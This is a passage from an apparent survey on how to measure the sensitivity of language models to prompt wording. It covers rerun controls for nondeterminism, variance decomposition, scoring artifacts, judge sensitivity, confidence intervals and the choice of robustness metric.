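Every definition so far attributes a changed result to the changed prompt, but results can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model solves every task with probability 0.7 under every wording. If it tries each task once with the original prompt and once with a rewording, the two results will differ on about 42% of tasks ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the results for a single task have a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A study that runs each wording once will attribute all of this variance to wording, although wording has no effect.

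### Identical prompts, different answers

Many researchers try to remove chance by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The answers often still vary between runs because servers process many requests together and split the arithmetic across processors, which changes the rounding slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter a lot for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

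In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15% between the best and worst run. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half the questions. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its output was identical every time. The cause is the way providers serve models, so newer models have the problem too.

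Small differences can grow larger in coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two agent frameworks on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per setup. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same setup, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

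Results on individual tasks can also change while the overall score stays stable. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) repeated its experiment three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A flip rate would include these changes even though the prompt was the same in every run.

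Even where temperature zero removes the randomness, it changes what the study measures. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it rounds probabilities up or down. If a rewording lowers the probability of the correct one-token answer from 0.51 to 0.49, a user who samples answers will barely notice, but at temperature zero the answer changes from always right to always wrong.

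### Rerunning the original prompt

A better remedy is to run the original prompt as a control, as many times as the perturbed ones, and score both sets by the same rule. This can matter a lot when the rule requires five passes out of five. In one framework, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run but only 15.5% in all of five runs. Five copies of the same prompt would therefore give it a Robust Drop of 55%, in the same range as the drops of 47% to 60% that ReCode reported for older models on reworded prompts.

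The control can take little work if the study only compares texts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested both exact repeats and perturbed versions of prompts at temperature zero. For GPT-4o mini, the average share of distinct outputs was 0.24 with exact repeats and 0.57 with perturbed prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.09 and 0.27. The perturbations clearly had an effect, but without the exact repeats a reader would have attributed all of the variation to them. These figures don't show whether correctness also varied.

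For a flip rate, the researcher has to rerun the rewording as well. Let $p$ be the probability of a pass with the original prompt and $q$ the probability with the rewording. The chance that the two verdicts differ, minus the average chance that two runs of the same prompt differ, is

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{different wordings}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{same wording twice}} \;=\; (p-q)^2.$$

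The result is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference. Rerunning only the original can give the wrong answer. For example, if $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$, the model always fails with the rewording. But two runs of the original differ half of the time, and so do one run of the original and one of the rewording, so the rewording appears to have no effect.

The corrected flip rate can look small because it squares the difference in pass rates. A fall in the pass rate from 0.7 to 0.5 is a drop of 20 percentage points, but it adds only 4 percentage points to the flip rate. The corrected flip rate is therefore best reported next to the drop in the pass rate.

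### How Brittlebench splits the variance

Romanou and colleagues designed Brittlebench to separate two reasons why a model's results vary: some tasks are harder than others, and some wordings of the same task give different results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $D$ the task and $P$ the perturbation. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{task part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}.$$

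The task part measures how much the average success rate differs between tasks. The prompt part measures how much the results differ within a task. A model's brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total. With $P_{mb}$ for the prompt part and $V_{mb}$ for the total variance of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, it is

$$\Pi_m = \frac{\sum_b P_{mb}}{\sum_b V_{mb}}.$$

In the earlier example, 15 of 100 tasks changed their verdict between two prompts. Each of those 15 has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the variance due to the prompt, averaged over all 100 tasks, is 0.0375. The total variance at an average accuracy of 57.5% is 0.244. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a brittleness score of 15%.

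On a single benchmark, the brittleness score equals PromptSensiScore divided by the highest PromptSensiScore possible at the model's accuracy. This makes it fairer for comparing strong and weak models. At 95% accuracy with 12 prompts, the highest possible PromptSensiScore is 0.104, so a seemingly very robust score of 0.05 corresponds to a brittleness of 48%. However, a very accurate model can have a high brittleness score and still fail rarely.

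The main experiment covered eight models, 15 perturbations and six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. This table shows each model's average accuracy on the original questions and under the single perturbation that hurt it most, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Original | Worst perturbation | Drop in points | Which one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
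| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 72.2% | 6.5 | Extra spaces within the text |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 | Typos |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 | Typos |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 62.0% | 16.5 | Quotation marks around the prompt |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 | Typos |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 | Typos |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 54.2% | 10.5 | Quotation marks around the prompt |
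| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 21.9% | 21.6 | Quotation marks around the prompt |

The abstract's figure of about 21% (the last row) is the loss for the smallest Llama model under its most damaging perturbation, and the typical loss is much smaller. In the brittleness scores, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. The prompt's share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, but on the other four benchmarks most of the variance came from the tasks.

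Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models before and after each perturbation, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. This number counts any change, including a swap between two nearly tied models. Rank correlation is more informative because it reflects how much the ranking changed. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0.94 when two neighbors among six models swap places. In prompts without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 when the perturbation added spaces around punctuation, equivalent to one or two such swaps, but only 0.63 when it padded the prompt with blank lines. The padding really did reorder the models, but it is hard to say whether the milder perturbations did, because the study didn't check how often the ranking changes when the same prompts are run twice.

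That gap affects the brittleness scores too. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so a task's results can differ because of wording or chance, and the prompt part of the variance includes both. They therefore call this part an upper bound on the variance that the perturbations cause. The invented model passes with probability 0.7 whatever the task or wording, so with many wordings its brittleness score would be close to 100%.

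### Adding the run as a third part

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gives the general reason why no clever analysis can repair this afterwards. With one observation for each combination of conditions, an effect specific to that combination and random noise fit the data equally well. With several runs per prompt, they come apart. Romanou and colleagues write out the three-part split in an appendix, with $R$ for the run:

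$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{task}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\text{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big]}_{\text{run}}.$$

An invented example with two tasks and two wordings shows how different the answers can be. The entries are probabilities of a pass:

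| | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Task 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The task part is the variance of the two row averages, 0.0625. The wording part is the within-row variance averaged over the rows, 0.025. The run part is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the four entries, 0.16. A two-part split would combine the wording and run parts and count 75% of the total variance as brittleness, although wording accounts for only 10%.

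Romanou and colleagues assume that variation between runs is negligible because their models ran almost deterministically. This assumption may be close to true for the open-weight models, which they ran on their own cluster, but it is harder to accept for the commercial models, given how much answers at temperature zero can vary on a provider's servers.

A few runs per prompt are too few if the researcher treats their averages as exact. With five runs of a prompt that passes with probability 0.7, the average still has a variance of $0.21/5 = 0.042$, so the averages for identical wordings would vary with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests 20 to 30 responses for most combinations of task and prompt when using this method. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to estimate the run variance from the repeats and subtract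 the noise that remains in the averages. Averaged over many tasks, this works with as few as two runs per prompt.

Run-to-run variation is also easy to overlook in a more elaborate analysis. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeated its runs and attributed only about 1% of the variance to them, but that figure covers shifts that raise or lower results across a whole run. About a quarter of the variance remained after the analysis accounted for benchmark, system, item and repeat. Much of that quarter presumably comes from the same system getting the same item right in one run and wrong in the next.

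### When the scoring is at fault

More runs and more wordings average out random variation, but they don't remove an error in the scoring method, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes. Brittlebench may have such an error. Its scoring program reads only the letter that a model puts inside an answer tag. When the prompt included worked examples, putting the prompt in quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would have scored about twice as high as 10.7%, since most of the questions have four options. Most likely, the model often left out the tag, so the program found no answer to score.

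Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of problem explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and compared two ways of scoring. The first used traditional rules, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options in multiple-choice questions. For open questions, the rules extract the answer from the text and match it to the reference. The second method gave another language model the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and had it judge whether the response was right.

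The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under the traditional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, rule-based scoring could match equivalent formulas, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

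The Gemma comparison changes the task as well as the scoring. The model never writes an answer under the traditional method, so some of the difference in results may come from the change in task. The comparison still shows that a study can't substitute option probabilities for the answer a user would read.

People also scored one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong. Correctness varied across templates for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions from GPQA. Hua and colleagues take the 73% figure as evidence that templates have minimal impact. The half-point standard deviation doesn't reflect changes in individual answers because it compares benchmark averages. Without reruns, it is impossible to tell how many of these changes came from the templates. Rigid scoring therefore explains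 the largest swings in benchmark scores, but the evidence doesn't show that individual answers are stable.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

If a language model does the scoring, its own reaction to wording becomes part of the measurement. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judge models on 880 items from four tasks. They gave each judge the same item under two differently worded instructions and repeated both, so that they could subtract the judge's disagreement with itself. This is the rerun control with both wordings repeated. They call the share of identical decisions the Judge Sensitivity Score, and their main measure is

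$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{\text{para}} - JSS_{\text{rep}},$$

where the first term compares the two wordings and the second compares identical prompts. A negative value means that rewording costs agreement beyond the judge's ordinary noise. The average was −0.181 for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, −0.057 for deciding whether a statement is factually correct, −0.045 for choosing the better of two responses and −0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

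Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. They grouped the judges by company before testing against that threshold, because models from one company resemble each other. Only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly above it. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, that loss fell to 0.074.

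Three judges on the coherence task show how noise can distort the corrected score:

| Judge | Same rating, identical prompt | Same rating, reworded prompt | $\Delta JSS$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | −0.332 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | −0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −0.054 |

DeepSeek looks the most stable in the last column, but its reruns agree least often in both of the others. This can happen because the corrected flip rate is the squared difference between the probabilities of a yes under the two wordings, and noise shrinks that difference. A judge that always answers yes under one wording and always no under the other has a corrected rate of 1. If noise blurs those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the rate is only 0.04. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where a judge's reruns agree less than 90% of the time.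 When they ran Claude Haiku inside an agent framework, agreement between its reruns on coherence dropped to 68.4%, and its measured sensitivity fell to −0.124. The reruns therefore have to use the same setup as the rest of the study.

These findings don't overturn those of Hua and colleagues, who gave their judge the correct answer, which made its decision much easier. They also kept the judge's instructions the same for all templates, so rewording those instructions would mostly have shifted all the scores together. The remaining risk is that a judge reacts to the style of an answer, which a reworded prompt can change without changing the content.

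### What running the code settles

Tests avoid much of this trouble. A program that returns the right values passes however the model phrased its explanation, and no judge has to interpret it. But the tester first has to find the program in the response. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for C++ programs and extracted the code between the markers that usually enclose it. About 2% of the responses from Llama and Qwen had no marked code, compared with about 12% from Gemma. The prompt had asked for code only, so some of these responses may have been good code without the markers.

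In a perturbation study, unreadable responses could be mistaken for an effect of wording on programming ability. If 2% of responses to the original prompt are unreadable and a rewording raises that to 12%, the pass rate can fall by up to 10 points with no change in the quality of the programs. Excluding the unreadable responses would also distort the comparison, because the two prompts would then be scored on different sets of tasks. It is better to count them as failures, since a user's tools might fail on them too, and to report their number separately for each wording.

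Weak tests are also a problem. In the C++ study, 291 of the 851 tasks had no public tests. The AI-written programs had about twice the odds of a memory error or similar fault at run time as human-written ones, even after the analysis accounted for code length and the share of tests passed. Two wordings can therefore have the same pass rate even when the programs they produce differ in quality.

A third complication is that perturbing a prompt can damage the code in it, as Brittlebench's results on HumanEval show. Changes to individual words lowered the pass rate of Qwen 3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the damage into their programs. For example, after a perturbation split words in the prompt, one model wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but can't run. HumanEval prompts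 contain the opening lines of a Python function, where splitting a word can break a variable name. If the tests run those damaged lines together with the model's continuation, even a perfect continuation fails. To learn how a model reacts to wording, a researcher should perturb only the description.

### An interval for the drop

After checking the scoring and completing the reruns, the researcher can calculate how uncertain the drop is. A study with 100 tasks and ten rewordings of each has 1,000 results, but they aren't independent, because a task that is hard under one wording is usually hard under the others. In the extreme case, all ten results for each task agree and the study has only 100 independent observations. A confidence interval that treats all 1,000 results as independent would then be too narrow by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Miller found nearly the same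 factor, 3.05, on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage.

The standard solution is to treat the task as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance, resamples whole questions and never single paraphrases. For a simple drop, a formula is enough. Let $a_i$ be the share of passes on task $i$ over all runs of the original prompt, and $b_i$ the share over all runs of its rewordings. The drop on that task is $d_i = a_i - b_i$. With $\bar d$ for the average over $N$ tasks, the standard error and the 95% interval are

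$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}, \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96\,SE.$$

In the example with 100 tasks, $d_i$ is 1 for the 10 losses, −1 for the 5 gains and 0 for the rest. The average drop is 5 points with a standard error of 3.9, so the interval runs from −2.6 to 12.6 points, which is compatible with no effect. Treating 60% and 55% as scores on different tasks would give a standard error of 7.0 points. Pairing the scores by task reduces the error because a hard task lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect.

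The formula also shows why the original prompt needs as many runs as the perturbed ones. Here are the 95% margins for the invented model that always passes with probability 0.7, on the 164 tasks of HumanEval:

| Runs of the original per task | Runs of rewordings per task | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±9.9 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±7.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | ±3.1 points |

If the original is run only once, the margin would still be ±7.0 even with an unlimited number of rewordings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports similar gains for comparisons between two models on HumanEval. At 50% accuracy, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one with averaged reruns. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that chance variation in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the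 choice of questions does, so reruns are often worth the extra computation.

The interval accounts for variation from the choice of tasks in the benchmark. It also accounts for variation from the choice of wordings if each task has its own randomly drawn rewordings. If all tasks share the same ten templates, an unusually bad template affects every task, and adding tasks doesn't average it out. The result then applies only to those ten templates.

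Tasks can also be related to one another, such as several issues from one code repository. Miller's clustered formula adds up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Clustering by repository matters most when a few repositories supply most of the tasks, but even the clustered interval is unreliable when there are only a handful of repositories. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does paired and clustered calculations.

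A claim that one model is more robust than another needs an interval for the difference between their drops. Suppose model A loses 6 points and model B loses 3, each with a margin of ±3.1. If the errors are independent, the difference is 3 points with a margin of ±4.4, so the two models may be equally robust, even though A's drop is statistically significant and B's isn't. Comparing more than two models takes more comparisons, which raises the risk of a false finding. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired and clustered calculations to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

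## Choosing a definition for a prompt perturbation study

Two hypothetical models show why the choice of definition matters. Each model writes programs for ten tasks, with each task worded in five ways, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Model A passes seven tasks under every wording and fails the other three under every wording. Model B passes four tasks under every wording and the other six under four of the five wordings.

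| Question | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a randomly chosen request succeed? | Mean | 70% | 88% |
| How many tasks succeed under every wording? | Worst of five | 70% | 40% |
| How many succeed under at least four wordings? | Four of five | 70% | 100% |
| On how many tasks does the wording change the verdict? | Mixed verdicts | 0 | 6 |
| How often do two wordings of a task give different verdicts? | PromptSensiScore | 0 | 0.24 |
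| How much of the variance comes from wording? | Brittleness score | 0% | 91% |

Model B does better on two of these measures and Model A on four. These results are consistent because each measure captures a different property. Model B fails only 12% of requests but has a brittleness score of 91%. The score is high because the tasks barely differ in difficulty for B, so wording accounts for nearly all of the small variance in its results.

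The choice also depends on what people do after a failure. A user of B who sees a test fail can rephrase the request, and any of the other four wordings will work. With A, rephrasing never helps. If nobody checks the programs, though, A has an advantage because it always fails on the same three tasks, which a team can learn to avoid. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, prefer predictable failures to rarer, unpredictable ones.

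### Letting the use decide

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the purpose of an evaluation should determine the measure and that no single measure suits everyone. They tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, mostly short language and reasoning problems, with many paraphrased instruction templates per task. With $\varepsilon_i$ for a model's accuracy under template $i$ and $I$ templates, they propose three measures:

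$$\text{MaxP} = \max_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{MaxP}\cdot\big(1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP})\big).$$

The maximum suits a developer who is building one application and can search for the best fixed template. The average suits companies that report the performance of a general-purpose model. The combined performance score (CPS) suits someone choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, where users write their own prompts.

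The choice of metric often changed which model ranked first. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B tied for first when models were scored by their best template, with an accuracy of 0.74, but its average accuracy across templates was only 0.17. For most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original template were not the top three by average or by maximum.

The general argument is sound, but two of the measures need care. The maximum of many noisy scores is too high even if the templates are equally good. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes that this happens even with a model that performs at chance. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each template on 100 examples. If a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions under each of 175 templates, its best template will score about 63% on average. They therefore advise developers to confirm the winning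 template on new examples.

A less stable model can get a higher CPS than a more stable one. Falcon's score on the rhyming task is $0.74 \times 0.43 = 0.32$. A model with an accuracy of 0.30 under every template would score 0.30, although it is perfectly stable and its average is much higher than Falcon's. None of the three measures captures worst-case performance, so they are of little use to someone who can't tolerate a failure.

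Other benchmark designers have adopted the proposal. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses all three measures. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for grading benchmarks, gives high scores only to benchmarks that use at least 50 prompts per task and report all three measures along with the gap between maximum and average. Reporting all of these helps readers with different needs, but researchers still have to name their main measure in advance, or they can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

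Hua and colleagues reply that rigid scoring produced much of the sensitivity in this line of research. The objection has some force because Mizrahi and colleagues required exact string matches on the tasks from two of their three benchmarks. But it concerns the size of the effect. If better scoring made all templates score equally, the three measures would coincide and the choice between them would no longer matter.

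Hua and colleagues also found that 12 templates gave nearly the same spread and ranking consistency as over 100 on one set of science questions. This suggests that 12 may be enough for averages over a whole benchmark, but it doesn't show that 12 are enough to find a rare failure on a single task. Their remedy, a judge model, also introduces some error. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge's default prompt disagreed with the consensus of several judge prompts in about 5% of cases, even on binary decisions.

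### Matching the definition to the purpose

Only a worst-case definition fits a situation where an attacker can edit a bug report that a coding agent will read, and can try thousands of versions first. The attacker will choose a damaging version on purpose, so it doesn't matter how often ordinary users would write it. Model B averages 88%, but such an attacker could make it fail on six of its ten tasks. The study needs to search thoroughly for damaging prompts, and it should report the result as an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy.

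*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) separates adversarial robustness from operational robustness, which concerns changes that arise without an attacker. Code studies often don't separate the two. For example, Liu and colleagues, who trained small code models on altered prompts, describe a threat model that includes both intentional and unintentional changes. One number can't measure both kinds of robustness well, because an attacker, unlike a hurried user, selects the most damaging change.

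For a study of ordinary users, whose wordings vary, the natural choice is average performance over a realistic distribution of prompts. This average predicts how often users will see failures. A company that sends Model B 10,000 requests a day can expect about 1,200 failures, however the model performs on the worst wording. A few garbled prompts in the perturbation set also have little effect on the average. However, the RealSWE study found that real requests often leave out information, so incomplete prompts need a separate analysis.

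Cao and colleagues make the best case for using worst-wording scores outside security. A person with a single request has no test set for comparing phrasings and can't tell in advance which one will fail. The study considers only fluent paraphrases, excluding typos and other damage because a flawed prompt can be expected to lower performance. But its worst score describes someone who happens on the worst of eleven wordings with every request. If the wordings are equally likely, the worst one comes up in one request in eleven. The average score measures how well the model usually does, while the worst score mainly shows how much the phrasing could matter.

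Probabilistic robustness suits users who need one particular task to work reliably, because it limits the share of wordings that may fail on that task. For example, a different warehouse employee might ask an assistant each evening for a script that cleans the day's stock file. An average over other tasks is of little use to these employees, and the tool might fail a worst-case standard because of a phrase that none of them would type.

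The right limit on the failure rate depends on whether someone checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. If a programmer reviews every script, a failure rate of 10% may be tolerable, and testing 29 random wordings without a failure is enough to support the claim that the rate is below that limit. If the script runs unattended on important data, the limit might be 0.1%, and supporting that claim takes about 3,000 random wordings without a failure.

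Without an answer key, a study can only test invariance, but this gives more information than it might seem. Suppose the request fixes the correct behavior for every input, and group the generated programs by how they behave. At most one group can be correct. If the largest group contains a share $m$ of the programs, then

$$\text{share of wrong programs} \ge 1 - m.$$

On each of Model B's six mixed tasks, the four passing programs behave alike and the fifth differs. This disagreement proves that at least 20% of the programs for those tasks are wrong, which gives a lower bound of 12% over all ten tasks, exactly B's failure rate. Model A's failure rate is 30%, but its bound is zero if its wrong programs for each task all behave alike, because agreement doesn't prove that programs are correct.

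Paul and colleagues' formal definition requires invariance, so a model fails on a changed description if its output differs enough from its output on the original. This counts a change from a wrong program to a right one as a failure. That is acceptable as a warning when nobody knows which program is right, but there is no reason to accept it when the task has tests.

A study that compares models should test them all on the same tasks and wordings, and its main measure should depend on what the winner will be used for. The table above shows that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking, but it doesn't always. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) compared several ways of combining scores across the turns of a conversation and found that the scores changed a lot but the rankings stayed fairly stable.

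The tasks shouldn't be chosen because one of the models did poorly on them. Cao and colleagues called a request sensitive if a model's best and worst scores on it were far apart. For a typical pair among their seven models, fewer than 20% of the requests that were sensitive for either model were sensitive for both. A benchmark built from one model's sensitive requests would therefore make that model look unusually fragile.

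### When a result is a worst case

Code studies usually make random, fairly natural changes that are meant to preserve the task, then run tests. For example, *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates changes to characters, words and whole paragraphs in three programming benchmarks and reports pass@1. According to Liu and colleagues, most evaluations measure changes in pass@k or a similar score. These scores are averages over simulated changes, so they support claims about ordinary use to the extent that the simulation resembles it.

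Other studies follow ReCode and require success on all five random versions of a prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on ReCode, calls this score "a very strict worst-case robustness metric". The score is strict, but five random draws can easily miss a rare failure, so "worst of five random wordings" would be a more accurate name than "worst-case".

A sampled worst case can still be useful. Of the measures tested in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025), worst accuracy was the most closely linked to how often a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question. Some link is inevitable, because answers that change can't all be right, but the result supports using worst accuracy as a warning sign of unstable answers.

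The term "worst case" is accurate if the claim covers a finite list of prompts and the study runs all of them. Suppose a coding tool inserts each request into a template with five on-or-off settings, such as whether to add a heading or put the request in quotation marks, which gives $2^5 = 32$ templates. If a deterministic model passes a task under all 32, no template in the tool can make it fail that task. The result doesn't cover other templates or a user's own paraphrases.

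If the model's answers vary between runs, the study has to estimate a success rate for each template, and the lowest estimate will be too low. If the true success rate is 80% under all 32 templates and each template is run ten times, the lowest observed rate will average about 51%. To avoid this bias, the researcher can use the first runs to identify the apparent worst template, then run that template again and report only the new result. This is similar to Mizrahi and colleagues' advice about the maximum.

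Paul and colleagues extend enumeration to a larger space by generating variants of the original description and testing them in order of distance from it until the model fails. They record the distances of the last success and the first failure, then average each over all tasks. Both numbers are necessary because the possible distances between texts have gaps, unlike those between images. For example, if variants exist only at distances 1, 2 and 5, and the model first fails at 5, it is safe up to 2 and there are no variants to test between 2 and 5.

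The list of variants only has to include every variant up to the first failure. A complete list would often be impossible. If the generator misses a closer variant on which the model fails, the method overstates the model's robustness. Simple edits, such as replacing one word with a synonym from a fixed list, can meet this condition, but free paraphrasing can't because nobody can list all the ways to phrase a request.

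### Whether high accuracy makes robustness automatic

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness appears by itself once a model has mastered a task, so researchers may be able to spend less effort measuring it. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They ran each example in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise settings (none, replaced spaces, or random strings around the prompt). A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency.

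Part of the relation between accuracy and consistency follows from how they are measured. A model with 100% accuracy must also have 100% consistency. At 45% accuracy, the average for the graduate-level questions, a model can get all 24 answers right on at most 45% of the examples, so it could be highly consistent only by repeating the same wrong answers. Most of the variation is also between easy and hard datasets, so the 92.4% mainly reflects that models are more consistent on easy ones.

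Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to rule out a trivial explanation with a random baseline, the probability that 24 answers match if each one's chance of being correct equals the model's overall accuracy. At 97% accuracy, the baseline is $0.97^{24}$, or 48%. On the film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models scored well above this, at 81% to 94%. But the baseline assumes that every review is equally hard. Scores above it show that errors cluster on the harder reviews, as they would for almost any model. Even on this easy task, 6% to 19% of the reviews got a different answer in at least one configuration.

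Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of gpt-oss were one percentage point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. In an older benchmark of questions about tables that the study cites, Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate of 14 models on one dataset but had the highest robustness score. It answered 4% of the questions correctly and scored 63% for robustness, because a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

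A second study reports a similar pattern for instructions rather than models. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions, including programming tasks, and had one model answer 11 versions of each. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average ratings had a smaller spread, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 and a fitted line of

$$\text{mean} = 93.6 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

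A ceiling on the ratings could produce almost the same line. Suppose the best answers to every instruction score about 93.6, and rewording lowers the scores of half the versions by $d$ points. The mean then falls by $d/2$ and the standard deviation is also $d/2$, so the slope is exactly −1. Some of the rewritten versions were also deliberately ambiguous, which may have changed the task.

The clearest counterexample comes from code. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short Python functions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.2% on the original functions. After changes that preserve a function's behavior, their scores moved far apart:

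| | Original code | Rewritten structure | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2's 99% accuracy on the original prompt may be the unusual result. When Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions but added instructions about types and error messages to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 76%, the same as on changed inputs. The model may have memorized the benchmark as published, though they didn't test this. Either way, accuracy on the original prompt did not predict accuracy on equivalent ones.

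This result is compatible with the pattern Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, because they averaged accuracy over all 24 configurations. Measured that way, GPT-5.2's accuracy would be far below 99%. But to compute that average, a researcher has to run the changed prompts, even though knowing the accuracy is supposed to make a robustness test unnecessary.

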